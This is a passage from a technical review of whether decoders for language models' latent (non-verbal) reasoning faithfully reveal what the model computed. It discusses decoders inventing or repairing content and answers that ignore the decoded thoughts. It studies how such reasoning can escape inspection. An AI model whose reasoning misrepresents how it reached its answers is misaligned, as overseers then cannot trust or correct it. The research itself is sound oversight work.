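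The map raised the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, by 0.61 compared with using the latent vectors unchanged. That baseline is easy to beat, and Chang and colleagues don't compare their map with one that always predicts the average hidden state at the end of a step. Such a map might also do well, because these hidden states probably have a lot in common whatever the problem. The map's output is another hidden state, which a person can't read, although they describe the map as reconstructing the text of the steps. When they used vocabulary projection instead, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time.

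Chang and colleagues' other experiments cast doubt on how much the models use these vectors. Removing all of them changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing them with the vectors from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas replacing written reasoning changed 95.0%. The researchers still call the early vectors critical, partly because small edits to a single early vector changed 21.5% or 24.1% of answers, depending on the type of edit. They designed those edits to make the correct answer more likely, so the result shows that the vector can influence the answer, but not how much it normally does.

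Using the map to adjust the vectors during reasoning raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The gains are small, but they appeared in all six combinations of model and method, so the map probably captures something useful.

### Token lists compared with sentences

A trained decoder is only modestly better than a good search through token lists at finding intermediate results in school arithmetic. Its main advantage is that it also shows how the numbers fit together. A token list for Billy's second group of customers might contain 2 and 4, which fits both 2+2 and 2\*2. To tell which is right from the lists, an inspector would have to edit the question and run the model again. LaDiR's sentence includes the multiplication and shows that the numbers count customers and DVDs. Forward chaining also works only for arithmetic, while a decoder trained on prose can, in principle, describe steps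 that contain no numbers.

Vocabulary projection, by contrast, works on models that nobody designed to be readable, but it may depend on how they learned to reason. Coconut and CODI both trained on written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, as well as Cywinski and colleagues, warn that projection may fail on models that learned latent reasoning without written solutions. A VAE needs written solutions too, but LaDiR and FLaRe explicitly train the reasoning model to produce vectors that the decoder can read.

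The two approaches also fail differently. If none of the lists for Carmen's problem contained 40, a reader would see that a step was missing. A VAE decoder would probably still write a complete, fluent solution that might be wrong, without showing which numbers came from the vectors.

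## What the code loses and what the decoder adds

Decoded text can misdescribe a latent thought by omitting or adding something. Omissions show up when a reconstruction test fails to return the original text. Additions are harder to catch because a decoder that guesses a word correctly scores as well as one that recovers it from the code.

### How much a code can hold

Ouali and colleagues trained one autoencoder on solutions written as equations and another on the same solutions in prose, each using eight vectors per solution. The equation autoencoder rebuilt 98.5% of unseen solutions exactly, compared with 43.8% for the prose autoencoder.

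This gap exaggerates how much mathematics the prose codes lose. An exact-match test counts "purchases" in place of "buys" as a failure, just like a wrong digit, and a longer text has more places for an error. If a prose solution had 60 tokens, each with an independent 98.6% chance of being correct, the whole text would match only 43% of the time. The gap was also smaller between the reasoning models trained on the two kinds of code, which got 48.6% of direct answers right with equations and 40.9% with prose. The prose codes must therefore keep much of the mathematics. Ouali and colleagues don't report whether the errors fell on numbers or on wording, which someone inspecting the model's reasoning would most need to know.

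LaDiR encodes prose one sentence at a time, so each code has less to hold, but a full solution depends on several codes. Suppose that each sentence comes back exactly 97% of the time (a hypothetical figure) and that errors are independent. A solution with seven sentences then comes back without any error with probability

$$0.97^7 \approx 0.81$$

Hwang and colleagues measured a rate of 98.5% for single GSM8K steps with GPT-2, which would give a result of 90%. Errors probably cluster in unusual solutions, so more of the other solutions would decode perfectly. A badly decoded sentence can mislead the reader, but it doesn't affect the next block, because the reasoning model continues from the vectors.

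In *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out that when a latent thought drops a condition of the problem, the omission isn't visible as it would be in a written solution. They therefore check whether the model can rebuild the question from its latent thought. For each question, their method generates 16 vectors, measures how well the model predicts the question from them, and adjusts a small set of temporary weights to improve that prediction. With an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method reached 73.3% accuracy on a set of competition problems, compared with 56.7% for an earlier latent method.

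The model then answers using its adjusted weights, with the question but not the latent thought in its input, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the thoughts became more complete. Recovering the question may also be the wrong standard for a latent thought. Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, require a good latent thought to leave out whatever the answer doesn't need. If a question about whether 13 is prime begins with a sentence about *Hamlet*, the thought should leave out that sentence. That makes sense for efficiency, but someone inspecting the model's reasoning may care about a sentence that looks irrelevant, such as a remark about which answer the user prefers.

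### Why more exact codes can work worse

A larger code can preserve more of the text, but the reasoning model then has more to generate. Ouali and colleagues varied the number and length of the vectors, training a separate autoencoder and reasoning model for each size.

| Size of the code | Reconstruction | Direct answers correct | Decoded answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 256 | 93.7% | 42.7% | 48.1% |
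| 8 × 512 | 96.8% | 47.1% | 53.2% |
| 8 × 768 | 96.4% | 44.4% | 49.7% |
| 16 × 512 | 98.6% | 39.7% | 45.3% |
| 32 × 512 | 99.4% | 25.4% | 32.3% |

(The standard size scores 96.8% here and 98.5% in the comparison with prose, so the figures are comparable only within one set of experiments.)

Going from 8 to 32 vectors removed about four fifths of the reconstruction errors but nearly halved the accuracy of direct answers. Ouali and colleagues explain that every detail a code preserves is another detail the model has to generate from the question. Yet the 32-vector code rebuilds only 2.6 percentage points more traces, so it can't hold much more information about the text. Accuracy may instead fall because the model has to generate four times as many numbers correctly. Part of the drop in accuracy could also come from the training settings. Ouali and colleagues found that larger codes need training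 on noisier mixtures, so a setting that works for eight vectors may not work for 32.

Across 66 autoencoders that differed in size, corruption, training data and other respects, the correlation between reconstruction and the accuracy of decoded answers was −0.12, so a linear fit would explain about 1.4% of the variation in accuracy. Reconstruction still matters, however. In the table, accuracy rises with reconstruction and then falls, and a relationship that reverses like this can have a correlation near zero. A code that loses too much can't support a correct solution, but above roughly 95% reconstruction, other properties seem to matter more.

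This conflict predates latent reasoning. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) found that text VAEs with better reconstruction typically had gaps between their codes and generated worse sentences. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) met an extreme case while building a language model that predicts one vector for every four tokens instead of the tokens themselves. Ten numbers per vector were enough to rebuild over 99.9% of tokens, but they found it practically impossible to train a language model on those vectors, because a small error in a vector could make it decode to completely unrelated tokens.

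Shao and colleagues solved this with a larger code of 128 numbers. They trained the autoencoder as a VAE and randomly removed parts of the input and the code. The decoder still got over 99.9% of tokens right despite sampling noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3, apparently because the extra numbers held redundant information. A larger code can therefore help if training makes it redundant, at least when each vector covers only four tokens.

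Kang and colleagues found a similar conflict in LaDiR. With one vector per sentence, the autoencoder lost necessary information. Reconstruction became nearly perfect at six vectors, but reasoning accuracy declined with more than six. The main results probably used four vectors, so those blocks may lose a little of the text.

They also tried putting more text into each block. GSM8K accuracy fell from 84.2% with one sentence to 78.4% with two and 72.0% with three. On competition problems it fell from 45.2% to 39.6% and 36.1%. Each sentence still had four vectors, so the difficulty must lie in generating more text at once. LaDiR and FLaRe both ended up denoising about 20 tokens' worth of text at a time, a sentence in LaDiR and a set of equations in FLaRe. Neither result shows that a single code could hold a long chain of reasoning in a form the model can still generate.

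### What the corruptions cost

In FLaRe, the deliberate damage to inputs and codes during training makes reconstruction less exact and answers more accurate.

| Corruptions used in FLaRe | Reconstruction | Direct answers correct | Decoded answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 43.8% | 49.4% |
| Noise and dropout | 99.6% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Token substitution and dropout | 94.2% | 44.5% | 50.8% |
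| Token substitution and noise | 96.1% | 44.8% | 51.0% |
| All three | 96.8% | 47.1% | 53.2% |

Token substitution accounts for almost all the loss of exactness. With only noise and dropout, the autoencoder fails to reproduce 0.4% of traces exactly, and adding substitution raises that to 3.2%. Substitution also improves the accuracy of decoded answers more than any other change, by 5.6 points, but it makes the decoder more likely to alter a correct trace.

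LaDiR depends much more on its corruptions. Kang and colleagues varied one at a time and kept the other at its best setting.

| Noise on the code (standard deviation) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 68.3% | 73.4% | 84.2% | 79.4% |

| Share of tokens substituted | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 70.2% | 78.3% | 84.2% | 64.0% | 32.4% |

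Removing either corruption lowered LaDiR's score by at least 14 points, while removing all three lowered FLaRe's by 3.3. LaDiR generates each block from its own earlier blocks, so a small error has more chances to affect the result, and its frozen decoder can't learn to tolerate noise. Too much substitution is worse than none. At a rate of 0.5, the encoder has to reconstruct sentences in which half the words are random, and much of the content can't be recovered from the remaining words.

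### When the decoder ignores the code

In posterior collapse, the decoder writes good text while the code carries no information. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* gives the classic account of how this happens in models of text. The decoder predicts each word from the code and the correct preceding words. Early in training, the code is mostly noise and the preceding words are already useful, so the decoder learns to rely on the words. Once it ignores the code, almost no training signal reaches the encoder, so the code never becomes useful.

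That paper's experiments also show how the strength of the decoder affects the code. On a standard set of news sentences, an ordinary language model had an average error of 100 per sentence. Adding a code reduced the decoder's error only to 99, with a KL term of 2. When the decoder couldn't see any preceding words, the code reduced its error from 135 to 110, with a KL term of 15. The weaker decoder used the code far more because it had no other source of information.

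By that logic, the large pretrained decoders in LaDiR and FLaRe should be especially prone to collapse. Their tiny KL weight prevents the usual form of collapse, and *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) describes lowering the weight as common practice in text VAEs. FLaRe's reconstruction score also rules out a complete collapse, because a decoder that is given neither the question nor the code couldn't reproduce the numbers in 98.5% of unseen traces.

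A strong decoder can still change what the encoder stores. Ouali and colleagues fine-tuned decoders with one and three billion parameters. The larger one raised reconstruction from 93.3% to 96.8% and the accuracy of decoded answers from 46.7% to 53.2%. It also raised the accuracy of direct answers, which the reasoning model produces without the decoder, from 40.8% to 47.1%. The larger decoder must therefore have led the encoder to produce codes that are easier to generate or use.

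Ouali and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the encoder can omit details when a stronger decoder can recover them. They don't test this directly, but it fits the gain in direct answers. If it is right, the vector contains less of the decoded text when the decoder is better.

### Fluent text from a poor vector

LaDiR's iPhone problem shows how a decoder fills gaps. In the problem, Suzy's phone is one year old, Ben's is twice as old as Suzy's, and Brandon's is four times as old as Ben's. In the sentence decoded from the first block at a noise level of 0.9, Alice is one year old and Bob is "2 years older than Alice", so Bob's age is 2 = 1 + 1.

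In the first block, the age of one, the comparison and the result of 2 are correct for the phones, but the names are wrong. "Two times older" has also become "2 years older", which would make Bob three, not two. The second block, which mentions an Instagram account, keeps Ben's name and the factor of four, but it multiplies four by one instead of two and attributes the result to Ben instead of Brandon. In both blocks, the correct and invented details are written in the same confident style.

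At a noise level of 0.8, the names and equations are right, but the first sentence gives Suzy's and Ben's own ages instead of the ages of their phones. This mistake is harder to spot because the arithmetic is sound, so someone who had only the decoded text would have no reason to doubt the first sentence. Kang and colleagues describe the early wording as noise that the model learns to ignore while it refines the reasoning. That may be true of the model, but a reader can't tell from the decoded text which words came from the vector.

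The noise in this example is deliberate, and the text is correct from a level of 0.7 onwards. But even a finished thought is never an exact code for its text. One way to find the words it specifies only weakly would be to add a little noise to it several times, decode each version and see which words change. This test wouldn't catch every word the decoder makes up, since a decoder strongly biased towards a wrong word might produce it each time.

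The error in the coin problem is in a finished chain, where the second block wrongly gives x + 30 as the number of silver coins. The third block uses the relation correctly. Kang and colleagues present the seven blocks as an example of consistent reasoning and don't mention the error.

If the decoder garbled a correct vector, it may have done so because it reads each block alone and can't check the second sentence against the definition of x in the first block. If the vector contained the mistake, the model may have recovered the right relation from the question, which it can still read. To find out which happened, a researcher could encode a correct version of the second sentence and compare the result with the model's vector, or replace that vector with the code for the faulty sentence and see whether the third block changes. Kang and colleagues report neither test.

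### What the question supplies

A decoder that receives the question as well as the code, as on FLaRe's language route, can supply much more of the information missing from the code. Ouali and colleagues trained versions of the autoencoder with different routes.

| Encoder reads | Decoder writes | Decoder sees the question | Reconstruction | Direct | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Prose | No | 43.8% | 40.9% | 44.7% |
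| Equations | Equations | No | 98.5% | 48.6% | 55.6% |
| Equations | Prose | Yes | Not reported | 46.3% | 59.8% |
| Equations | Both | For prose only | 99.1% | 50.7% | 61.3% |

When the encoder's input was equations, the version that wrote only prose had less accurate direct answers than the version that wrote only equations, but its decoded answers were 4.2 points more accurate. Its thoughts were apparently no better, so the decoder probably used the question to solve part of the problem. The same effect may have raised the decoded accuracy in the last row, which is 61.3%. Another table in the paper lists what appears to be the same autoencoder, with identical reconstruction and direct accuracy, but only 56.9% of its decoded answers are correct. Using the language route for the 61.3% result could explain the difference, but Ouali and colleagues don't say which route they used.

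The decoder might still write a correct solution for most questions if it received the question and a meaningless vector instead of the code. It is a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions, and a similar model that reasons in writing gets 72.4% of GSM8K questions right. A person reading a solution written without the code would learn how the decoder solves the problem rather than how the reasoning model did.

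A simple control would measure this. The researcher would give the decoder the right question with a latent thought from a different question, or with an average thought, and count how many of its solutions were still correct. Seddik and Fard use a control of this type for a different purpose. They measure how far a model's next-token predictions move when a latent thought replaces written reasoning, and compare that with the change when nothing replaces it:

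$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{error with the thought}}{\text{error with nothing in its place}}$$

A thought scores 0 if it works no better than having no thought, and 1 if it works as well as the text. The same formula could measure how much more a code reduces a decoder's error than the question alone can.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) shows why the control matters. It examined methods in which one language model describes the internal vectors of another. On questions such as which currency a country uses, the better method scored 64% with Llama vectors, the same as a model given only the original text. With a Ministral model, the method scored 61% and the text-only model 68%. When the describing model had knowledge that the other model lacked, it used that knowledge to fabricate answers. These methods use ordinary internal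 vectors rather than VAE codes, but a VAE decoder that receives the question could fail in the same way.

### What the preceding text supplies

The way researchers score reconstruction can also make a code look better than it is. If the test uses teacher forcing, as training does, the decoder is given the correct earlier tokens instead of its own, so its mistakes don't carry forward.

Suppose the code for the sticker problem has lost the 9, and the decoder guesses 8. With teacher forcing, that token counts as wrong, but the decoder then receives the correct 9 and can calculate 18 and 21, so it gets nine of the ten tokens right. When it writes by itself, it continues from its own 8 and produces 8\*2=16 and 16+3=19, so four of the ten tokens are wrong, including the answer. An inspector would see this second text, because there is no correct text to guide the decoder at inference.

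Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much a language model contributes under teacher forcing in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They froze the model and, for each text, adjusted a single input vector until the model could predict the text from it. With Llama 3.1 8B, which LaDiR uses as its decoder, one vector was enough to predict 1,568 tokens from a book with at least 99% accuracy. But the model could already predict many of those tokens from the preceding words, so the vector added only about 1,094 correct predictions. Attributing every correct prediction to the vector would overstate its contribution by over 40%.

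Exact match avoids the problem of corrected mistakes. If the decoder's most likely token is right at every position under teacher forcing, the decoder will also write the same text by itself when it always picks the most likely token. Ouali and colleagues use exact match, so teacher forcing doesn't inflate their 98.5%. Kang and colleagues train LaDiR's decoder with teacher forcing and don't specify how they score its reconstructions. Even exact match counts results that the decoder calculated as if the code had stored them.

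### Whether the decoder repairs mistakes

Training on damaged inputs may also teach the autoencoders to correct real mistakes in the reasoning, which would hide the errors an inspector wants to find. This is an inference from the training method. Neither Kang and colleagues nor Ouali and colleagues report a reconstruction test on incorrect reasoning.

Some evidence from other systems points that way. *MacTok* (2026) trains an image autoencoder to rebuild complete pictures from partly hidden ones, so its decoder has to supply content that the encoder never received. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to arithmetic. During training, it randomly changes some values in a model's intermediate states, so the model has to detect and correct wrong values before continuing. This ability to make corrections is the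 purpose of that training, but it would be a fault in a system meant to reveal a model's reasoning.

Ouali and colleagues train FLaRe's autoencoder only on traces that end in the right answer, so it gets little training in reproducing mistakes. Token substitution could also explain why more correct traces come back altered, if the autoencoder sometimes treats an unusual number as corrupted and replaces it with a more common one. A general loss of precision would have the same effect, and the reconstruction score can't distinguish the two explanations.

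The substitutions rarely resemble real mistakes, however. The replacements come from a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, of which only 1,110 are numbers (one for each string of up to three digits). The probability that a number in the input becomes another number is therefore only about $0.3 \times 1{,}110/128{,}000 \approx 0.0026$. The sticker trace contains six numbers, so a plausible wrong number would appear in it about once in 64 training passes. The autoencoder mostly learns to repair damage such as 9\*harbour=18, and it might not treat 9\*2=17 as damage.

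Some mistakes survive decoding. While LaDiR was solving its Countdown puzzle, the decoder wrote the false equation 54-25=28. FLaRe's decoder gave a wrong final answer for 63.4% of GSM8K questions when the reasoning model took only one denoising step. Many of those texts may contain equations with correct arithmetic but the wrong numbers or operations for the question, and Ouali and colleagues don't report how many contain false arithmetic. If the decoder repairs arithmetic, false equations should be rare in its output even when the final answer is wrong.

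When Kuratov and colleagues replaced book passages with random words, the longest text that one vector could hold fell from 1,568 tokens to 792. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty by nearly the same total amount in both cases, but random words are harder to predict, so fewer of them fit. By the same reasoning, a strange solution should need more space in a code than a conventional one, and an autoencoder might lose the strange parts first. But *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) reports that autoencoders sometimes rebuild abnormal data well, even though anomaly detection relies on them rebuilding it badly.

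A researcher could easily test this directly by changing the sticker trace to 9\*2=17 and 17+3=20, encoding it, and checking whether the decoder returns 17 or 18. Repeating the test with a wrong plan, such as 9\*2=18 followed by 18-3=15, would show whether the decoder also corrects errors that aren't arithmetic. Both of those equations are true, so the decoder would be less likely to change them. If the decoder returned 18 for the first trace, a small classifier trained to tell codes of correct traces from codes of incorrect ones could help locate the cause. If the classifier worked, that would mean the code still held a sign of the mistake and the decoder had corrected it. Failure would suggest that the encoder had already removed it.

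## Whether the answer follows the decoded reasoning

An accurate decoder can still give a false account of how a model reached its answer, because the model never uses the decoded text. With FLaRe's symbolic route, each output depends on the following:

$$\hat z \sim p_\theta(z \mid q), \qquad a \sim p_\theta(a \mid q, \hat z), \qquad r \sim p_\psi(r \mid \hat z)$$

Let $q$ be the question, $\hat z$ the generated thought, $a$ the direct answer and $r$ the decoded text. Changing $r$ can't affect $a$, and the model may get $a$ from $q$ without using $\hat z$. Yuan and colleagues note that an answer can look plausible even when the thought is missing part of the problem, because the model still has the question.

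As with SELR's consistency scores, comparing the text with the answer doesn't settle the matter, so researchers have to change the thought itself.

### The twin test

Ouali and colleagues do this with pairs of questions that differ in one number. In their example, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in 3 years. The equations are the same as in the sticker problem, 9\*2=18 and 18+3=21. In the altered question, which they call the twin, Ann is 8, so the equations become 8\*2=16 and 16+3=19.

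The researchers run the model on the twin question and save the resulting thought, then give the model the original question with the twin's thought swapped in. If the model answers 19, it has followed the swapped-in thought, and if it answers 21, it has followed the original question. Any other number counts as neither. FLaRe generates both thoughts from the same starting noise, so random variation doesn't add to the difference between them.

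A pair qualifies only if the changed number appears once in the question and is used in only one step, and if every result stays a whole number. The new number and the new answer also can't appear in the original solution, so a model can't score by repeating a number from that solution. These conditions left 824 pairs.

| Model | Follows the thought | Follows, on pairs the model solves unaided | Keeps the original answer | Neither |
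|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.2% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| FLaRe, stage 1 | 39.7% | 91.4% | 8.7% | 51.6% |
| FLaRe, stage 2 | 37.3% | 76.1% | 15.0% | 47.7% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 68.4% | 19.8% | 48.4% |
| PCCoT | 27.7% | 62.3% | 20.8% | 51.6% |
| Coconut | 7.3% | 19.2% | 29.5% | 63.2% |

The first column of figures makes the latent models look worse than they are. The written-reasoning model received the correct equations for the twin, which Ouali and colleagues had recomputed from the reference solution. The latent models received their own thoughts, many of which were wrong and so couldn't lead to the twin's correct answer. When FLaRe gave neither answer, it had also failed on the twin by itself in 98% of pairs in stage 1 and 96% in stage 2. The stage 1 model therefore got at least half of the twins wrong, so its follow rate could hardly have exceeded 50%.

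The second column of figures counts only the pairs for which a model answers both versions correctly without a swap. On these pairs, the answers of FLaRe's stage 1 model nearly always follow the thought. Those of CODI and PCCoT do so about two thirds of the time, and Coconut's a fifth of the time.

Ouali and colleagues assume that the inserted thought in these pairs is right. That is probably too strong, because a model can solve the twin from the question alone even when its thought is wrong. Some of the cases where the answer doesn't follow the inserted thought may come from such pairs.

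The result for CODI is hard to reconcile with Chang and colleagues' finding that swapping in another problem's vectors changed only 2.5% of answers from Coconut and CODI. CODI normally gets 55.6% of GSM8K questions right, but with the twin's vectors it gave the original answer on only 19.8% of pairs. Unless the selected questions were unusually hard for it, the swap changed at least a third of its answers. The two procedures must differ in some way that affects the result.

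The answer can also follow the decoded reasoning without depending on its intermediate steps. FLaRe's code covers the whole solution, including the final 19, so the model could copy the 19 from the vectors without using the 16. With written reasoning, the model could likewise copy the answer from the last equation. A researcher could check by encoding and inserting an inconsistent trace, such as 8\*2=16 followed by 16+3=25. An answer of 25 would mean that the model copied the final number, an answer of 19 would mean that it recalculated from the 16, and an answer of 21 would mean that it used the question. The test would work only if the autoencoder kept the false sum instead of correcting it. Ouali and colleagues don't report such a test.

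### When the text shows the changed value

FLaRe's decoder usually shows a changed intermediate result, more often than vocabulary projection does for the other models. For the pairs where the edit changes such a result, Ouali and colleagues also checked whether the answer changed to match.

| Model | Answer is the twin's | Text shows the twin's values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, stage 1 | 44.1% | 81.0% | 40.5% |
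| FLaRe, stage 2 | 44.1% | 81.5% | 41.8% |
| CODI | 40.3% | 24.8% | 16.1% |
| PCCoT | 34.9% | 32.7% | 13.5% |
| Coconut | 8.9% | 44.7% | 6.4% |

When FLaRe's answer follows the twin, the decoded text shows the twin's values more than 90% of the time. For CODI and PCCoT, the figure is about 40%, so vocabulary projection usually does not reveal what changes their answers.

An inspector has to reason in the other direction, from the decoded text to the answer, and FLaRe does less well on this test. When the text shows the new value, the model gives the twin's answer only about half the time. For Coconut, the rate is about one in seven. Coconut's vectors often contain the right intermediate value, but the model seldom uses it.

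Ouali and colleagues say that in the other half of FLaRe's pairs, the twin's thought usually goes wrong after the changed value, so the model's answer matches neither the twin's correct answer nor the original's. Suppose Ann's twin thought decoded to 8\*2=16 and then 16+3=18, and the model answered 18. The pair would count as a failure to follow, even though the model's answer matches the decoded text.

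If that explanation is right, the text matches what the model did more than 41% of the time. A better measure would be how often the direct answer equals the decoded answer from the same inserted thought, whether or not either is correct. Ouali and colleagues have both answers for every thought but don't report how often the two answers match.

### Right answers with wrong decoded reasoning

The model's answer can also differ from the decoded text's answer in ordinary use, without any swap. After a single denoising step, FLaRe's stage 2 model answers 56.7% of GSM8K questions correctly, while the decoded text has the right answer for only 36.6%. Even if the model answered all of that 36.6% correctly, it would also be right on another 20.1% of questions (265 of the 1,319) where the text is wrong. So the text is wrong for at least 35% of the model's right answers. For the stage 1 model, the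 two accuracies are 55.3% and 40.6%, so the text is wrong for at least 27% of its right answers.

The gap closes quickly as the number of steps grows. At five steps, 60.8% of stage 2's decoded answers are correct, compared with 58.5% of its direct answers. At 20 steps the figures are 62.6% and 59.1%, so on at least 46 questions the text is right and the model's answer is wrong. There could be more, because mismatches in opposite directions cancel out in these totals. An inspector who wants the text to match the answer should avoid the single-step setting, even though it is the fastest.

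There are two ways the reasoning model could answer correctly when the decoded text is wrong. The rough thought might contain the answer in a form that the model can use but the decoder can't, or the model might work out the answer from the question alone. Ouali and colleagues replaced or removed the thought to test how well the model could answer without it.

| What the model answers from, besides the question | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
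|---|---|---|
| Its own thought | 55.3% | 59.1% |
| The average thought | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| No thought | 40.6% | 39.3% |
| Another question's thought | 5.9% | 21.6% |

With the thought removed, the stage 2 model still gets 39.3% right, two thirds of its normal score. Replacing the thought with an average one may be a fairer comparison, because removing it entirely gives the model an input unlike any in its training. The average contains nothing specific to the question, yet accuracy with it is over 47% in both stages. By this measure, the thought's information specific to the question adds about 8 points to accuracy in stage 1 and 12 in stage 2.

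Both explanations for the single-step mismatch are therefore probably true. The question alone is enough to get many of the answers right. But 56.7% is well above 47.3%, so the rough thought also contributes something that the decoder often fails to turn into a correct solution.

Stage 1 gets 40.6% of questions right with no thought but only 5.9% with another question's thought, so the model follows a wrong thought even on some questions it could have answered without one. Reporting only one of these figures for FLaRe would be misleading, because the first shows whether the model needs a thought and the second shows whether its answer follows the thought it is given.

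*CALR* (2026) examined two systems whose latent thoughts derive from images of text. One needed its continuous vectors to answer, but was insensitive to the problem-specific information in them. The other, whose thoughts were discrete codes, ignored them. Its accuracy was about 53% with the right codes and stayed between 51% and 53% when the codes were taken from another example, all identical, random or missing. Without the question, its accuracy fell to 1%. Decoding either system's thoughts, however accurately, would reveal little about how it reached a particular answer.

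### What training for accuracy does to the thoughts

In stage 2 of FLaRe, the answer's error trains the whole process of generating a thought. Accuracy rose, but the follow rate on pairs the model solves unaided fell from 91% to 76%. Ouali and colleagues say the model relies a little more on the question after this training.

A likely reason is that stage 2 rewards a right answer even when the model's own thought is wrong, so the model does better if it learns to discount thoughts that don't fit the question. The replacement test supports this, since accuracy with another question's thought rose from 5.9% to 21.6%. Discounting such thoughts would also lower the follow rate in the twin test, because a thought about Ann at age 8 doesn't fit a question in which she is 9. The share of pairs on which the model kept its original answer did rise, from 8.7% to 15.0%.

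On this account, stage 2 changed how readily the model overrides a thought that looks wrong, but need not have reduced its use of its own good thoughts. The gap between its own thought and the average one even grew, from 8 points to 12.

Overriding bad thoughts improves the model's accuracy but makes its reasoning harder to inspect, because the decoder shows what a thought contains but not whether the model has disregarded it. If the model overrides most bad thoughts, a correct answer will appear beside a faulty decoded solution that didn't affect it. An inspector might then report a reasoning error that had no effect, or treat occasional mismatches as normal and miss one that matters.

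This evidence is limited because each stage solves a different set of pairs unaided, so the 91% and 76% come from different sets of questions. Over all 824 pairs, the follow rate fell by only 2.4 points. Ouali and colleagues also trained a version of stage 2 without the answer loss, but they report only its accuracy. Running the twin test on it would show whether that loss is responsible for the drop. They also don't run the twin test on LaDiR, whose second stage likewise sends the answer's error back through the thoughts.

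### How reliance varies with the task and the training

The effect of removing the latent thoughts varies widely by task. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, studied Coconut on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. They fine-tuned four pretrained models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters and found that removing every latent thought lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. This agrees with the early-stopping result of Dilgren and Wiegreffe.

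Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also looked at what Coconut's thoughts contained. Suppose that Rex is a dax, every dax is a wug and every wug is a blicket, and the question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A model that reasons in writing favours "wug" at first and "blicket" at the end. Coconut's thoughts were easy to read and even correct, but they favoured the final answer from the start and kept repeating it, with no intermediate steps. The researchers conclude that the model finds the answer while it processes the question and then copies it from one thought to the next.

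Unlike the pretrained models, small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles needed the thoughts to answer accurately. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with them and 13.8% without. A 12-layer model of the same size and depth as GPT-2 fell from 91.2% to 34.1% without them, so capacity alone can't explain why the pretrained models didn't need the thoughts. Pretraining or fine-tuning may have encouraged the shortcut of answering without them.

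The shape of the network also mattered. Among models with about 15 million parameters each, a wide two-layer model fell from 96.0% to 30.9% without its thoughts, while a narrow 12-layer model fell only from 72.4% to 70.0%. All of these models used the same method, so one latent reasoning model's dependence on its thoughts is weak evidence that another model depends on its own.

In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model makes more use of its latent thoughts when they are tied more closely to written steps. They compared four methods. Coconut and CODI leave the content of each thought mostly unconstrained. CoLaR trains its thoughts to match averages of the written tokens. SIM-CoT, which they applied to CODI, adds a decoder trained to recover the corresponding written step from each thought, so it is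 the most similar of the four to a system with a trained VAE decoder.

Just before the answer, they added random noise to the latent vector. The noise was about 100 times as long as the vector, enough to obscure the vector's contents. For comparison, they added the same noise to the last token of written reasoning. These are the scores with Llama 3.2 1B.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K with noise | ProsQA | ProsQA with noise |
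|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100% | 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100% | 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| Written reasoning | 61.7% | 0.03% | 90.6% | 0.4% |

On arithmetic, SIM-CoT lost much more accuracy than CODI, so training the thoughts to be decodable seems to have made the answers depend on them more. With GPT-2, though, the two ended up almost level, at 7.1% and 8.9%. On the logic puzzles, SIM-CoT lost hardly any accuracy. Although its decoder had learned to turn each thought into a written step, the model could still answer 97.6% of the puzzles with the last thought wrecked. Training with a decoder may lead a model to use its thoughts on tasks where it needs them, but it doesn't stop the model from taking a shortcut when one exists.

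If a method keeps its accuracy under the noise test, it doesn't need the damaged vector, but a collapse in accuracy is harder to interpret. A ProsQA puzzle offers two possible answers, so a model that had lost all its reasoning could still guess right about half the time. Accuracy with written reasoning fell to 0.4%, although the noise hit only one token and left the earlier steps in place, so the noise must have stopped the model from giving a valid answer. A method whose accuracy collapses may therefore have depended on the vector's content, or the noise may just have broken it.

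Cui and colleagues also ran the models with no latent steps, which avoids this problem. On GSM8K, CODI with Llama kept about 30% accuracy, while CoLaR fell almost to zero. On ProsQA, CoLaR fell to about the level of guessing, while the other methods' accuracy hardly changed. CoLaR therefore does seem to depend on its thoughts, though it is the least accurate of the four methods on arithmetic.

The proposed trade-off is that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts but makes the latent thoughts less able to represent several possible solutions. With GPT-2, 100 samples from a modified Coconut gave 15.8 different answers on average, compared with 3.2 from CoLaR. With Llama, however, CoLaR gave 7.6, while CODI, which has weaker supervision, gave 6.4. It is therefore less certain that stronger supervision limits the range of solutions than that it reduces shortcuts.

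### Readable patterns without the mechanism

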